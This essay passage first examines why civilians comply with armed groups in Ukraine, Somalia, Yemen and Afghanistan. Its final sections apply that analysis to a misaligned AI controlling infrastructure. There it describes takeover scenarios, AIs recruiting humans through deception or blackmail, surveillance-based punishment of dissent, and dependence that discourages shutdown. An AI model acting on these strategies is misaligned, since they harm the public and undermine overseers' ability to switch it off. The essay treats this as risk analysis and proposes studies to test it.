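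Critics object that the law also covers people who kept their towns running. A court sentenced one electrician to three years in prison after he helped restore power to a damaged city, although an appeal court reduced the sentence. A vet received ten years in absentia for taking an administrative job in the local veterinary service. By late 2024 the authorities had opened more than 8,400 investigations and prosecuted hundreds of people, and courts convicted almost everyone they tried.

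People can also suffer without a trial. Veronika, a child psychologist in Kharkiv region, counselled frightened women during the occupation and wrote a newspaper article about supporting children in wartime. Ukraine's security services cleared her after the army retook her city, but local officials stopped a charity from employing her. When residents of another retaken city asked their mayor, who had fled before the Russians came, how they should have fed their families without working, he told them they should have eaten worms.

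Treating such people as collaborators may weaken the law as a deterrent. Suppose an electrician regards a conviction as a loss of 100, and informing on neighbours carries a 40% chance of conviction if Ukraine returns. If electricians who only repair power lines have a 5% chance of conviction, informing adds an expected loss of 35, but if they have a 30% chance, it adds only 10. Much longer sentences for informers would restore some of the difference, but Human Rights Watch found that courts had sometimes given identical sentences for very different acts. Some Ukrainians it interviewed also thought the law gave people who had stayed a reason to fear their own government's return.

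In May 2024 Ukraine's prosecutor general told regional prosecutors to distinguish criminal collaboration from unavoidable dealings with the occupiers. It is unclear how much this instruction has changed practice. In July 2026 ODIHR reported that residents still faced Russian pressure to cooperate, and unfair prosecution by Ukraine under vague laws if they did.

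## Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan: taxes, money and phone networks beyond the front line

In occupied Ukraine, the officials who pay pensions to people with Russian passports have soldiers and police nearby, so it is hard to tell how much dependence on services alone would influence people's behavior. Armed groups in Somalia, Yemen and Afghanistan have influenced what people do even in places where the troops belonged to their enemies.

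Until the summer of 2021, maps showed the Afghan government controlling most of the country's districts and the Taliban only a small share. That August, the Taliban took over the country. In *The tyranny of color-coded maps*, Bahiss, Jackson and colleagues (2022) argue that the change looked sudden only because observers had misunderstood the situation. In many districts marked as the government's, the Taliban were already in charge in practice, and the government kept only a minimal presence.

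In *Rethinking armed group control* (2022), Bahiss, Jackson and colleagues conclude that armed groups often care more about controlling people's behaviour than holding land, and that they can control behaviour far beyond the places where they have fighters. The researchers interviewed 45 people in northern Afghanistan, including Taliban commanders, and also studied Mali and Somalia. When the Taliban could move only at night, they told villagers to come to them to pay taxes. In Somalia, people from government areas travel 30 or 40 kilometres to use al-Shabaab's courts, which many consider faster and fairer than the state's.

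Some of this evidence is less of a problem for Kalyvas than it seems, because he would count a village that the Taliban could enter at night as partly under their control. Places that a group can't patrol at all are a harder test of his theory.

*Social Control in Civil Wars* (Jentzsch and Steele, 2023) distinguishes territorial control, which is access to land and its resources, from social control, which is access to people and their resources. A group with only territorial control has a corridor, such as a drug route through empty country, while one with only social control has a network of people it can tax or mobilise without holding the ground they live on. Kalyvas's theory assumes that "rule presupposes a constant and credible armed presence", so it cannot easily account for such networks.

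The distinction is useful, but it doesn't explain why people comply. To find out, we have to ask what would happen to someone who refused. The group might attack them or withhold something they can't get elsewhere.

### Paying al-Shabaab in Mogadishu

African Union troops drove al-Shabaab, an Islamist insurgent group allied with al-Qaeda, out of Somalia's capital in 2011, but the group still taxes the city. *Commerce under siege* (2025), a report by GI-TOC, a Geneva-based organisation that studies organised crime, draws on more than 70 anonymous interviews with businesspeople, residents and security officials in the capital.

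Al-Shabaab demands 2.5% of a business's accumulated wealth each year, which it calls *zakat*, after the Islamic duty to give alms. Importers also pay the group on goods arriving at the port, and again if their lorries pass its checkpoints inland. Small traders such as street hawkers are supposed to be exempt from *zakat*, but vendors in Mogadishu's Bakara Market have been paying $50 to $250 a month in protection fees, according to African Arguments' *What Al-Shabaab Understands About Somali Authority*.

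To charge these taxes, al-Shabaab has to know what people own. Port employees reportedly pass it cargo manifests. GI-TOC identified five notaries who were said to give the group details of land, vehicle and business sales. It also identified a junior city employee who reported property deals in return for 5% of the money collected. Al-Shabaab calls estate agents, recites the details of a sale they have just made and tells them what to pay. A business owner's agent can sometimes dispute an assessment by showing documents that support a lower one.

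One study estimated that al-Shabaab raised about $56 million in Mogadishu in the year to August 2020, roughly a third of its revenue. The Hiraal Institute, a Somali research organisation, estimated the group's total revenue at $15 million a month or more, with over half coming from the capital (Garowe Online's *Al-Shabaab revenue "improves" amid onslaught by SNA and AU forces*). That would be over $90 million a year from the city. Both estimates are rough because neither al-Shabaab nor the people who pay it publish accounts, but they suggest that many firms pay.

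In early 2024 callers from al-Shabaab told the owner of the SYL Hotel to pay $12,500 in tax. The owners refused, apparently because they felt safe behind government checkpoints near the presidential palace. About a month later, a suicide bomber blew up a vehicle at the hotel and five gunmen held it through the night, killing several people. Investigators arrested 16 suspects, including five guards from the checkpoints that were supposed to protect the hotel. We can't be sure that the unpaid tax was the reason for the attack, because government officials often used the hotel and al-Shabaab had already attacked it at least four times.

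In late 2023 Somalia's intelligence agency ordered businesses to install security cameras, and many did. Al-Shabaab then bombed shops that had complied. Explosions in Bakara Market on 6 February 2024 killed at least eight people, and shop owners afterwards got anonymous calls warning them against cameras. The UN Panel of Experts (2025) counted ten more attacks on businesses with cameras, or on their owners, in October and November 2024.

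Al-Shabaab doesn't have to attack often to make people pay. If a trader owes $10,000 and values what an attack would destroy at $500,000, paying is cheaper than refusing when refusal carries more than a 2% risk of attack. The government has threatened to confiscate the property of firms that collaborate with al-Shabaab. If the trader had a 10% chance of losing $50,000 this way after paying, paying would cost $15,000 on average, and the trader would refuse unless the risk of attack was above 3%. But GI-TOC found no case in which the government had carried out its threats.

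In August 2022 Somalia's president declared "total war" on al-Shabaab. The army and clan militias retook dozens of communities, and in January 2023 the government announced that it had frozen 250 bank accounts. Many businesspeople in Mogadishu stopped paying al-Shabaab. Some switched off their phones to avoid demands, or moved temporarily to Istanbul, Nairobi or Dubai. When the offensive stalled later in 2023, most started paying again.

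The fighting was outside the capital, and government forces held Mogadishu throughout. Contrary to Kalyvas's assumption, traders therefore seem to have considered which side could punish them in future, as well as who controlled their street that day. This evidence is only suggestive, because the government was also putting more pressure on businesses in the same months.

Al-Shabaab has advantages besides fear. The African Arguments article describes al-Shabaab checkpoints that charge fixed, published rates and give traders a receipt, which lets them through the next checkpoint without paying again. Soldiers at government roadblocks demand bribes and keep the money. Al-Shabaab also lends money. One struggling construction company borrowed nearly $500,000 in return for 20% of its profits over six years, and has since done well.

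Even so, al-Shabaab's tax in Mogadishu depends on the threat of violence. The group doesn't run the port or the market, so it can't shut anyone out of them. People also avoid its taxes if they can. Traders in Baidoa and two towns on the Kenyan and Ethiopian borders increasingly bring goods in through distant ports to escape double taxation on the road from Mogadishu, according to the Rift Valley Institute's *Brokering Trade Routes* (2023). A shop owner in Bakara Market can't avoid the tax by changing routes, and can't rely on the police for protection. By some estimates, al-Shabaab has compromised about a third of the city's police to some degree.

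Al-Shabaab has no garrison in Mogadishu, but it has bombers and gunmen there. On Kalyvas's scale the city is probably in zone 2, where he expects only committed people to help the insurgents. The traders who pay al-Shabaab also pay the government, and most of them are not committed to the group. Many resent it. Their behavior fits well with Kalyvas's idea that people collaborate to stay safe, but contradicts his prediction about where they will do so.

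In February and July 2025 the authorities again warned businesses not to pay al-Shabaab, but the UN panel found that the extortion continued. The group has since regained a lot of territory elsewhere, according to a Foreign Policy report summarised in allAfrica's *Al-Shabab Remains Stronger Than Ever After Two Decades of Peacekeeping in Somalia* (2026). In November 2026 Somali commandos were trying to stop it taxing the harvest north of the capital (allAfrica, *Somali Danab Commandos Launch Security Operations in Middle Shabelle Against Al-Shabaab Extortion*, 2026). Foreign troops were also starting to leave the country (Garowe Online, *As foreign troops withdraw from Somalia, could al-Shabab take over?*, 2026). Jentzsch and Steele note that a group can use its networks to take territory when circumstances change, as the Taliban did in 2021.

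### Yemen's two rials

The Houthis, the armed movement that rules northern Yemen, have had more services to withhold. When they seized the capital, Sanaa, in 2014, they gained control of the head offices of most of the country's banks and telecom companies, including YemenNet, the main internet provider. People in government-held cities such as Aden kept using networks run from Sanaa because for years they had few alternatives. The government launched its own provider, Aden Net, in 2018, but it reached far fewer people.

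These customers were paying companies under Houthi authority and exposing their communications to them, even if they hated the Houthis. Nobody had to threaten them, because a merchant in Aden who needed to be online had no good alternative. This is collaboration only in a very limited sense, since the money helped the Houthis but the merchant had little choice and gave them no loyalty.

The currency split in a similar way. In 2016 the government moved the central bank's headquarters to Aden and then printed large numbers of new banknotes. In December 2019 the Houthis banned these notes in their territory and gave people a month to hand them in. The old notes were scarce and held their value, while the new ones kept depreciating. By mid-2024 a dollar cost about 530 rials in Sanaa and about 1,900 in Aden.

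At those rates, 100,000 rials in new notes were worth about $53, and the same sum in old notes about $189. A labourer in Aden who sent 100,000 rials to his parents in Sanaa could expect them to receive about 28,000 in old notes, before any other fees. A Houthi rule therefore determined how much his family could buy with wages he earned in government territory.

Armed men enforced the ban inside Houthi territory, so people there obeyed it, as Kalyvas would expect. The ban's effects in Aden depended on trade and family ties. Roughly two-thirds of Yemenis lived under the Houthis, so banks and merchants elsewhere could hardly stop dealing with them.

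In 2024 the government tried to break this hold. At the end of March the Houthis issued a new 100-rial coin, and days later the central bank in Aden told banks to move their headquarters there within 60 days. It later barred dealings with six banks that had not complied, and in July it revoked their licences, which threatened to cut them off from the international financial system. Banks that stayed could lose their foreign business, but moving could mean losing staff, assets and most of their customers in the north.

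The Houthis relied on threats as well as on the banks' dependence. They blamed Saudi Arabia, the government's main backer, and their leader, Abdul-Malik al-Houthi, threatened to attack Saudi banks, airports and ports in return. On 23 July 2024 the UN envoy, Hans Grundberg, announced that the two sides had agreed to cancel their recent measures against banks, refrain from new ones and expand flights from Sanaa. The government had given up its strongest financial weapon, and the country still had two currencies.

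Both kinds of pressure therefore mattered in Yemen. Dependence meant that the government's order hurt banks and their customers, and the threat of missiles meant that it also put Saudi Arabia at risk. Since the settlement dealt with both at once, we can't tell whether either alone would have been enough.

The banks' dependence had limits. In early 2025 the United States again designated the Houthis a foreign terrorist organisation and imposed sanctions on individual Yemeni banks. Banks that stayed in Sanaa now faced a much greater risk of losing access to dollars, and in March the central bank in Aden said that most of them had decided to move their headquarters. Carrying out such a decision is harder than announcing it, because the banks' customers and branches in the north can't move with them.

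### Switching off the phones in Afghanistan

With mobile phones, Afghan villagers could report on the Taliban without walking to an army post. In February 2008 a Taliban spokesman told the phone companies to switch off their signals at night, saying that foreign troops used them to track fighters. When the companies didn't comply, the Taliban began attacking masts in the south, and companies there started shutting down service after dark. The New York Times reported that by 2011 there were night shutdowns in parts of more than half of Afghanistan's provinces, including places where the government had troops.

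Informing was safest at night, when a villager could phone from home without neighbours watching. A call at night could also warn soldiers about a bomb while someone was still burying it. Suppose the villager would lose 100 by being caught and gain 15 from a successful tip. If calling at night carries a 10% risk of being caught, the expected loss is 10 and the expected gain is 13.5, so the villager calls. If waiting until daylight raises the risk to 20%, the expected loss is 20 and the expected gain is 12 even if the tip is still useful, so the villager says nothing.

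The Taliban threatened the phone companies. Masts are expensive, stand in the open and can't be moved easily, and guarding every one would have taken far more soldiers than the government could spare. A few fighters who could reach some of the masts were enough to make the companies comply, so the Taliban didn't need to own the network or know how to run it.

The shutdown worked on the villagers, though, because they had no alternative. It stopped calls even from people willing to die opposing the Taliban, so it could prevent some defection without changing anyone's mind or frightening any particular villager. An observer who saw fewer tips might wrongly conclude that the village had become more loyal to the Taliban.

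It is uncertain how much informing fell, because villagers could still call by day, and some could use satellite phones or speak to soldiers in person. The shutdowns also made it harder for security forces to trace fighters' phones, so any benefit to the Taliban may have come partly from that.

### When networks help informers

The best evidence that the Taliban had reason to worry comes from Iraq, which had almost no mobile service before the American invasion in 2003. In *Is the Phone Mightier Than the Sword?* (2015), Jacob Shapiro and Nils Weidmann combined data on one company's network from 2004 to 2009 with records of insurgent attacks. They compared how violence changed in districts and around individual masts as coverage grew.

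Shapiro and Weidmann found that more phone coverage led to fewer attacks, even though insurgents use phones to coordinate and to set off bombs. They argue that phones made it easier and safer for civilians to pass on information. This fits the later evidence from Iraqi tip lines.

The study can't fully separate the effect of tips from that of eavesdropping, because the masts that carried informers' calls also let the Americans intercept insurgents' calls. Companies may also have built masts where they expected security to improve. Comparing changes in the same places over time makes that explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

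Jan Pierskalla and Florian Hollenbach (2013) found that mobile coverage in Africa made violent conflict more likely, which they attributed to easier coordination among people who wanted to fight. Whether phones reduce or increase violence may depend on whether soldiers can act on tips and keep callers' names secret. In much of rural Africa, the state may have been unable to do either.

The Taliban used phones too, which may be why they demanded a shutdown only at night. As rulers, they have since tried broader shutdowns. In September 2025 they cut off fibre-optic internet in several provinces, saying they wanted to prevent immorality. At the end of the month, internet and mobile service went down across the country, disrupting banks and flights. Service returned after about two days.

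## Would people cooperate with a misaligned AI that ran daily life?

The Taliban could shut down phone networks they didn't run because their fighters could reach the masts. An AI system might one day run the networks but have no fighters. If it were misaligned, with goals its makers and users would reject, people would have to decide whether to keep cooperating with it.

The argument that most of them would has three steps:

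1. Most people comply with whoever controls their safety and livelihood.
2. A misaligned AI might come to hold such control.
3. So most people might cooperate with it without sharing its aims.

This inference applies a pattern from human wars to a situation that has never occurred. The pattern has known exceptions, such as the peace community in San José, and extending it to an AI is a forecast. The conclusion also depends on "control" meaning the same thing in both cases. Whoever controlled a village in the wars could usually kill people there. An AI that ran payments, electricity and communications would have infrastructural control, or power over services people need in daily life, but it might be able to hurt people only by withholding those services.

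"Cooperation" can also mean several things. An AI might need only that customers keep using it and that nobody switches it off, which is much less than the Vietcong asked of rice farmers.

### Two routes to control

The first route is slow dependence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that even incremental improvements in AI could erode people's influence over the economy, culture and the state. Institutions currently need people to work, pay taxes and obey the law more or less voluntarily, which gives people influence even between elections. If AI systems do the work instead, institutions can manage without people's participation and have less reason to serve them.

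Opting out also becomes more expensive as others adopt AI. Suppose a baker would give up $5 a day to keep AI out of her business. As long as AI would save her only $3 a day, she does without it. Once every other bakery uses it and has cut its prices, doing without it costs her $12 a day, so she starts using it, although she dislikes it as much as before.

This could happen without any AI seeking power, which makes it more plausible. But it fits poorly with Kalyvas's model, in which people choose between two rivals. A baker who depends on dozens of AI systems from different companies has no single ruler to obey or rival to defect to.

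The second route, open conflict, fits better. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano (2023) imagines a world where AI systems run factories, data centres and much critical infrastructure before anything goes wrong. They also monitor each other and do much of the law enforcement, because events have become too fast and complicated for people to follow. Misaligned systems behave well as long as people or other AIs would stop them if they didn't.

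Christiano, an AI safety researcher, compared what might follow to a revolt or coup, in which each AI system joins only once it expects the others to. A shock such as a war could start the process by making it harder for people to respond. As with Kalyvas's villagers, the systems' obedience under firm control doesn't show what they would do if control weakened. Christiano called his conclusions speculative and put the likelihood of such outcomes in the "tens of percent".

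In some accounts of an AI takeover, the AIs also recruit human allies by paying, deceiving or blackmailing them, or by promising to treat them well afterwards. The allies might rent servers or buy property in their own names. This would be much like the collaboration Kalyvas describes, since the AIs would be competing with human governments.

The two routes could happen in sequence. Slow dependence could lead to roughly the situation in which Christiano's conflict starts, where the world has already handed its infrastructure over to AI.

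### What AI assistants handle in late 2026

Meta released its personal AI agent, Muse, on 8 September 2026, and it reached the top of Apple's free app chart, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI’s Muse Rival Arrives Half-Baked* (2026). OpenAI announced a rival service, Dots, three weeks later. Dots can browse the web, send emails and make purchases unprompted, using any accounts the user has given them access to, according to Forlini's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). On 2 December, OpenAI expanded access from its $100-a-month plan to its $20-a-month plan, and to Europe.

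These agents can reach a large part of someone's life. Each Dot has its own cloud computer, keeps working while the user is away and can connect to more than 4,000 apps (Keverenge (2026), *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*). Muse and Dots can both access emails, logins and calendars (Parvez (2026), *OpenAI Dot vs. Meta Muse*). A ChatGPT preview lets some American subscribers link accounts at more than 12,000 financial institutions (Digital Watch, *OpenAI tests financial data integration in ChatGPT*). More than 200 million people a month were already using ChatGPT for budgeting and planning, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT now wants access to your bank account*.

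This is still far from infrastructural control. An assistant might pay an electricity bill, but it doesn't decide whether the power stays on, and the shops and banks it deals with also serve people who have no assistant. Users can disconnect their accounts. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions, and OpenAI said in *Introducing ChatGPT agent* that users of that earlier agent could stop a task at any point. Someone who gives up a Dot has to book their own flights, a much smaller loss than Ivan faced in occupied Mariupol, where he couldn't get his HIV medicine without a Russian passport.

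OpenAI has more power over these agents than any user does. Privacy International's *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* notes that the earlier agent ran on OpenAI's servers. Dots also run in the cloud, so OpenAI could presumably shut them all down at once. It can also change which models they use, and in November it began sending some of their tasks to cheaper models than the one it had launched them with.

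Agents that run on people's own machines would be harder to recall. InternetUA's *Meta та OpenAI просувають ШІ-агентів Muse і Dots для повсякденних завдань* (2026), an article on a Ukrainian technology site, describes one such agent, OpenClaw, which inspired Muse. It also reports that Meta and OpenAI expect people to become more attached to their services as agents become part of their routines. If the companies are right, leaving will get harder even if disconnecting an account stays as simple as it is now.

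### The seven mechanisms without soldiers

Five of Kalyvas's seven mechanisms could operate through infrastructure alone, at least for a while. He thinks one of the seven, violence, makes the other six possible, so he might doubt that any of them would last without it.

The clearest reason to cooperate would be the benefits the AI provided. If it paid pensions or managed the supply of medicine, people would have a strong reason to keep it running, whatever they thought of it. But it would lose their cooperation if a rival could switch it off or move the payments to another system, just as an armed group that gave away land would lose support if a rival could take the land back.

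Monitoring wouldn't need soldiers either. An assistant that reads its user's email and calendar could learn more about a household than any Vietnamese hamlet chief did. But identifying disloyal people achieves little without a way to stop or punish them.

An AI that chose what news people saw could also make itself look like the winning side. In *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, an AI runs most social media algorithms and uses them to promote favourable stories about the chief executive it serves. This might work only until someone tested it. If one city switched the AI off and still had electricity, people elsewhere would start to doubt that the AI was invincible.

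The fourth mechanism, which Kalyvas calls mechanical ascription, is support that no longer feels like a choice. It would probably take the longest to develop, since even in the Spanish town that became Nationalist, only the next generation grew up united. People who had never moved money or booked a doctor without AI might similarly come to take its role for granted, and families who earned their living from it might do so sooner. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, imagines workers and companies that depend on AI forming an "AI-loyalist" bloc.

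The AI's opponents could produce the by-products of control. If anti-AI militants treated every user as a loyalist, ordinary users might come to fear them, as the residents of Tacloban came to fear the guerrillas.

Without physical force, an AI could coerce people only to some extent. It could kill someone by withholding insulin or ruin a family by freezing its bank account. But people with another supplier could ignore such threats, and cutting off an engineer's salary wouldn't physically stop the engineer from unplugging a server. To stop the engineer, the AI would need robots, armed people, or police who acted on its records without checking them.

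Of these mechanisms, shielding collaborators most clearly requires force, as the Germans found in occupied Ukraine. If a government arrested people for helping an AI, the AI might be able to warn them, but it couldn't keep the police out of their homes.

### Switching it off

If an AI can be shut down centrally, as guerrilla control of a village could not be, the people whose cooperation matters most are the engineers, executives and officials who could shut it down. There may be only a few hundred of them, so the cooperation of millions of ordinary users would matter less than civilian cooperation did in the wars.

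Those few people might still leave it running. Suppose they think there is a 10% chance that the AI is misaligned, and that if it is, leaving it on would do 1,000 units of harm. The expected harm of leaving it on is 100 units. If switching it off would do only 20 units of harm through late payments and missed deliveries, they should switch it off. If hospitals and power stations have come to depend on it, so that switching it off would do 150 units of harm, they should leave it on. The expected harm of leaving it on is the same in both cases, and nobody in the example likes the AI or fears punishment from it.

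Yemen's government faced a similar problem when it tried to force banks out of Houthi territory, and it backed down, though the Houthis' threats against Saudi Arabia also affected the outcome.

A tested backup that reduced the harm of a shutdown from 150 to 50 would make switching off the better choice again. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report about people using AI to seize power, recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. This could help against a misaligned AI too, unless the providers' systems failed together. Christiano thinks they might, because systems trained in similar ways may develop the same problem.

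The 10% estimate may also be unreliable. If AI systems do most of the monitoring, the people deciding on a shutdown would rely on those systems to assess how dangerous AI is.

### Watching people without informers

An AI that could read everyone's messages wouldn't need people to denounce their neighbours. It could identify opponents wherever its network reached, even in places like Kalyvas's contested villages, where people are too afraid to inform.

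The AI would make many mistakes in identifying people who help its opponents. Suppose it watches a million people, of whom 1,000 are secret helpers. If it identifies 90% of the helpers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else, it flags 900 helpers and 9,990 innocent people, so about 92% of those it flags are innocent.

Even so, punishing everyone the AI flags could deter people, because defecting would raise a person's risk of punishment from 1% to 90%. If the punishment does 100 units of harm, defecting adds an expected loss of 89 units. A defector has only a 10% chance of getting away with it, so only someone who values defecting at more than 890 units would do it. Most of those punished would be innocent, mainly because there are so few defectors, but any one loyal person would still be much safer than a defector.

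The result depends heavily on how much of daily life the AI can monitor. If half of defectors' activities were offline, so that the AI caught only 45% of defectors, the threshold would fall from 890 to 80. Cash, paper records and face-to-face meetings would help them much as secret doctor's appointments helped people without Russian passports in Melitopol.

Automated monitoring would also change the role of private quarrels. A villager who wanted a neighbour's land could no longer get him killed just by naming him to the local committee. He might instead plant incriminating messages on the neighbour's phone, and there might be no committee of people who knew both men to notice the deception.

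### Helping without knowing it

In the war cases, people usually knew which armed group they were dealing with, even if they sometimes knew little about its aims. But someone might work for a misaligned AI for years while believing they worked for a bank.

In the AI Futures Project scenario, a chief executive wants to make his company's AI secretly loyal to him and needs access to restricted systems. He tells a few employees on the security and alignment teams that he is investigating insider threats, and they give him access. The AI in this story does what he wants, but AI Futures Project points out that events would look practically the same from outside if the AI were exploiting him and planned to turn on him later. Employees might help in either case without being able to tell which it was.

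These employees count as collaborators, but Kalyvas's explanation doesn't apply to them, because they are doing what their boss asked rather than trying to stay safe from an AI or back the winner. So if a misaligned AI got a great deal of help, the reasons might differ from the reasons people help armed groups, and in that case we could learn little about it from evidence on civil wars.

The war evidence becomes more relevant once people find out that the AI is misaligned. Some would stop cooperating at once. Others would have jobs, debts or medical treatment that depended on the AI, and would face a choice more like the one in occupied Ukraine. An AI that relied on people's ignorance could therefore lose many helpers as soon as they learned the truth, unless they already depended on it.

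### When a ruler doesn't need people

Kalyvas's model assumes that armed groups want something from civilians. Forethought's report gives a reason to doubt that a ruler with advanced AI would. Dictators today still need soldiers, officials and workers, who might refuse orders or go on strike. If AI systems and robots could replace them, strikes and civil disobedience would have much less effect.

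Forethought's report focuses mainly on human leaders, but the point applies at least as strongly to a misaligned AI. The report also considers a coup whose leaders wrongly believe their AI is aligned. They might succeed for a time, until the AI took power from them.

Automation makes the argument about cooperation less important but the outcome worse. An AI that gets work worth 50 a day from a town and spends 20 on supplying the residents has a reason to keep supplying them. If robots take over most of the jobs and the residents' work is now worth only 10, supplying them loses the AI 10 a day, so their obedience no longer protects them.

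People would probably keep some bargaining power as long as machines needed them for physical work. A misaligned AI might run a power company's accounts and still need someone like the Ukrainian electrician who repaired his city's damaged lines. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to operate and that mass production could bring this below $1. Robots that could match people at every task would still require considerable technical progress. People's cooperation would be most valuable, and refusing it most effective, before such robots were common.

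### Would people resist?

Jedlička, a researcher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts like Kulveit and colleagues' leave out organised resistance. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the Swing Riots of the 1830s. More recently, Hollywood writers went on strike partly over AI, and other opponents of AI have held hunger strikes or tried to corrupt training data. Psychologists have found that people who feel they are losing a freedom often try to regain it, a response called reactance.

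These are good reasons to doubt that everyone would submit quietly, but they are weaker evidence that resistance would work. Jedlička acknowledges that the machine-breakers' direct impact was often short-lived. They were also fighting machines that threatened their livelihoods, whereas the argument here is about people whose livelihoods depend on the AI. Jedlička expects both kinds of people to exist and to come into conflict. Under Kalyvas's theory, which side someone takes may depend less on their opinion of AI than on what they would lose by opposing it.

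Timing is a better reason for optimism. Jedlička argues that people may react to the prospect of very powerful AI before it arrives and so change how companies and governments develop it. The baker in the earlier example could resist with the least loss before her competitors adopted AI. Resistance at that stage would weaken the second step of the argument, that an AI might gain control, but would not contradict the first. Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in Europe, China and the United States, so some places might be able to manage without it for longer.

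Civil wars also differ in that they divide people. In Vietnam, both sides had committed supporters. A misaligned AI might have far fewer than the Vietcong did, because almost everyone would have an interest in stopping an AI whose goals they would reject. But a shared interest doesn't ensure that people act together, as the free riders in El Salvador showed.

An AI could also inspire a loyalty that few armed groups get. In a study that Jedlička describes, children formed strong bonds within days with robots that couldn't speak, and turned to them for comfort when separated from their mothers. This suggests that some people might defend an AI out of affection, even when it was no longer in their interest, though it doesn't show that adults would obey a machine.

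The analogy to civil war is strongest for routine compliance with an AI that controls something people can't get elsewhere. Occupied Ukraine shows how much people can be pressured to comply when they depend on an authority for services and it can also use force. Yemen shows that people may keep paying companies under a hostile authority even when no one threatens them. The analogy is much weaker for active, risky help. Armed groups usually got such help through conviction, force, or protection from a rival, and an AI that controlled only infrastructure would have little ability to use force or protect people.

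### Evidence that could test the argument

Surveys would be the easiest way to collect evidence, but they would measure attitudes, and people may not know how they would behave towards a ruler they have never lived under. Experiments could measure behaviour directly.

Researchers could give volunteers an AI assistant to manage their money and appointments for six months, and let a random half keep an equally good alternative. The assistant would then ask everyone to do something they would rather not do, such as share their contacts. If 30% of those with an alternative agreed and 60% of those without one did, dependence would account for the 30-point difference. A human manager would make the same request of another group. If the same share agreed, people would be complying with whoever controlled the service, and it would matter little whether that was an AI.

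A different experiment could test how much people's help depends on not knowing that an AI is misaligned. Researchers would truthfully tell some users that an assistant had acted against its makers' instructions in a test, then compare how many of them disconnected it with how many uninformed users did. If hardly anyone disconnected it, even though alternatives were easy to find, habit or indifference would explain their cooperation better than fear.

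Researchers could study real changes in service, which would involve higher stakes than a laboratory can. OpenAI offered Dots to $100 subscribers more than two months before it offered them to $20 subscribers, so researchers might be able to see whether people with more experience of the agents found it harder to leave after a price rise. But the two groups differ in income and enthusiasm, so a comparison would be more convincing if a company had chosen at random who got access first. Outages that hit only some regions would also help with this problem, especially if researchers recorded who had kept a backup and what people would agree to in order to get the service back.

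Hospitals, banks and power companies could also practise running without AI for a day. This would give a direct estimate of the harm a shutdown would do, which people would have to weigh when deciding whether to switch the AI off. A planned drill would probably underestimate the harm, because staff could prepare for it and would know that the AI was coming back.
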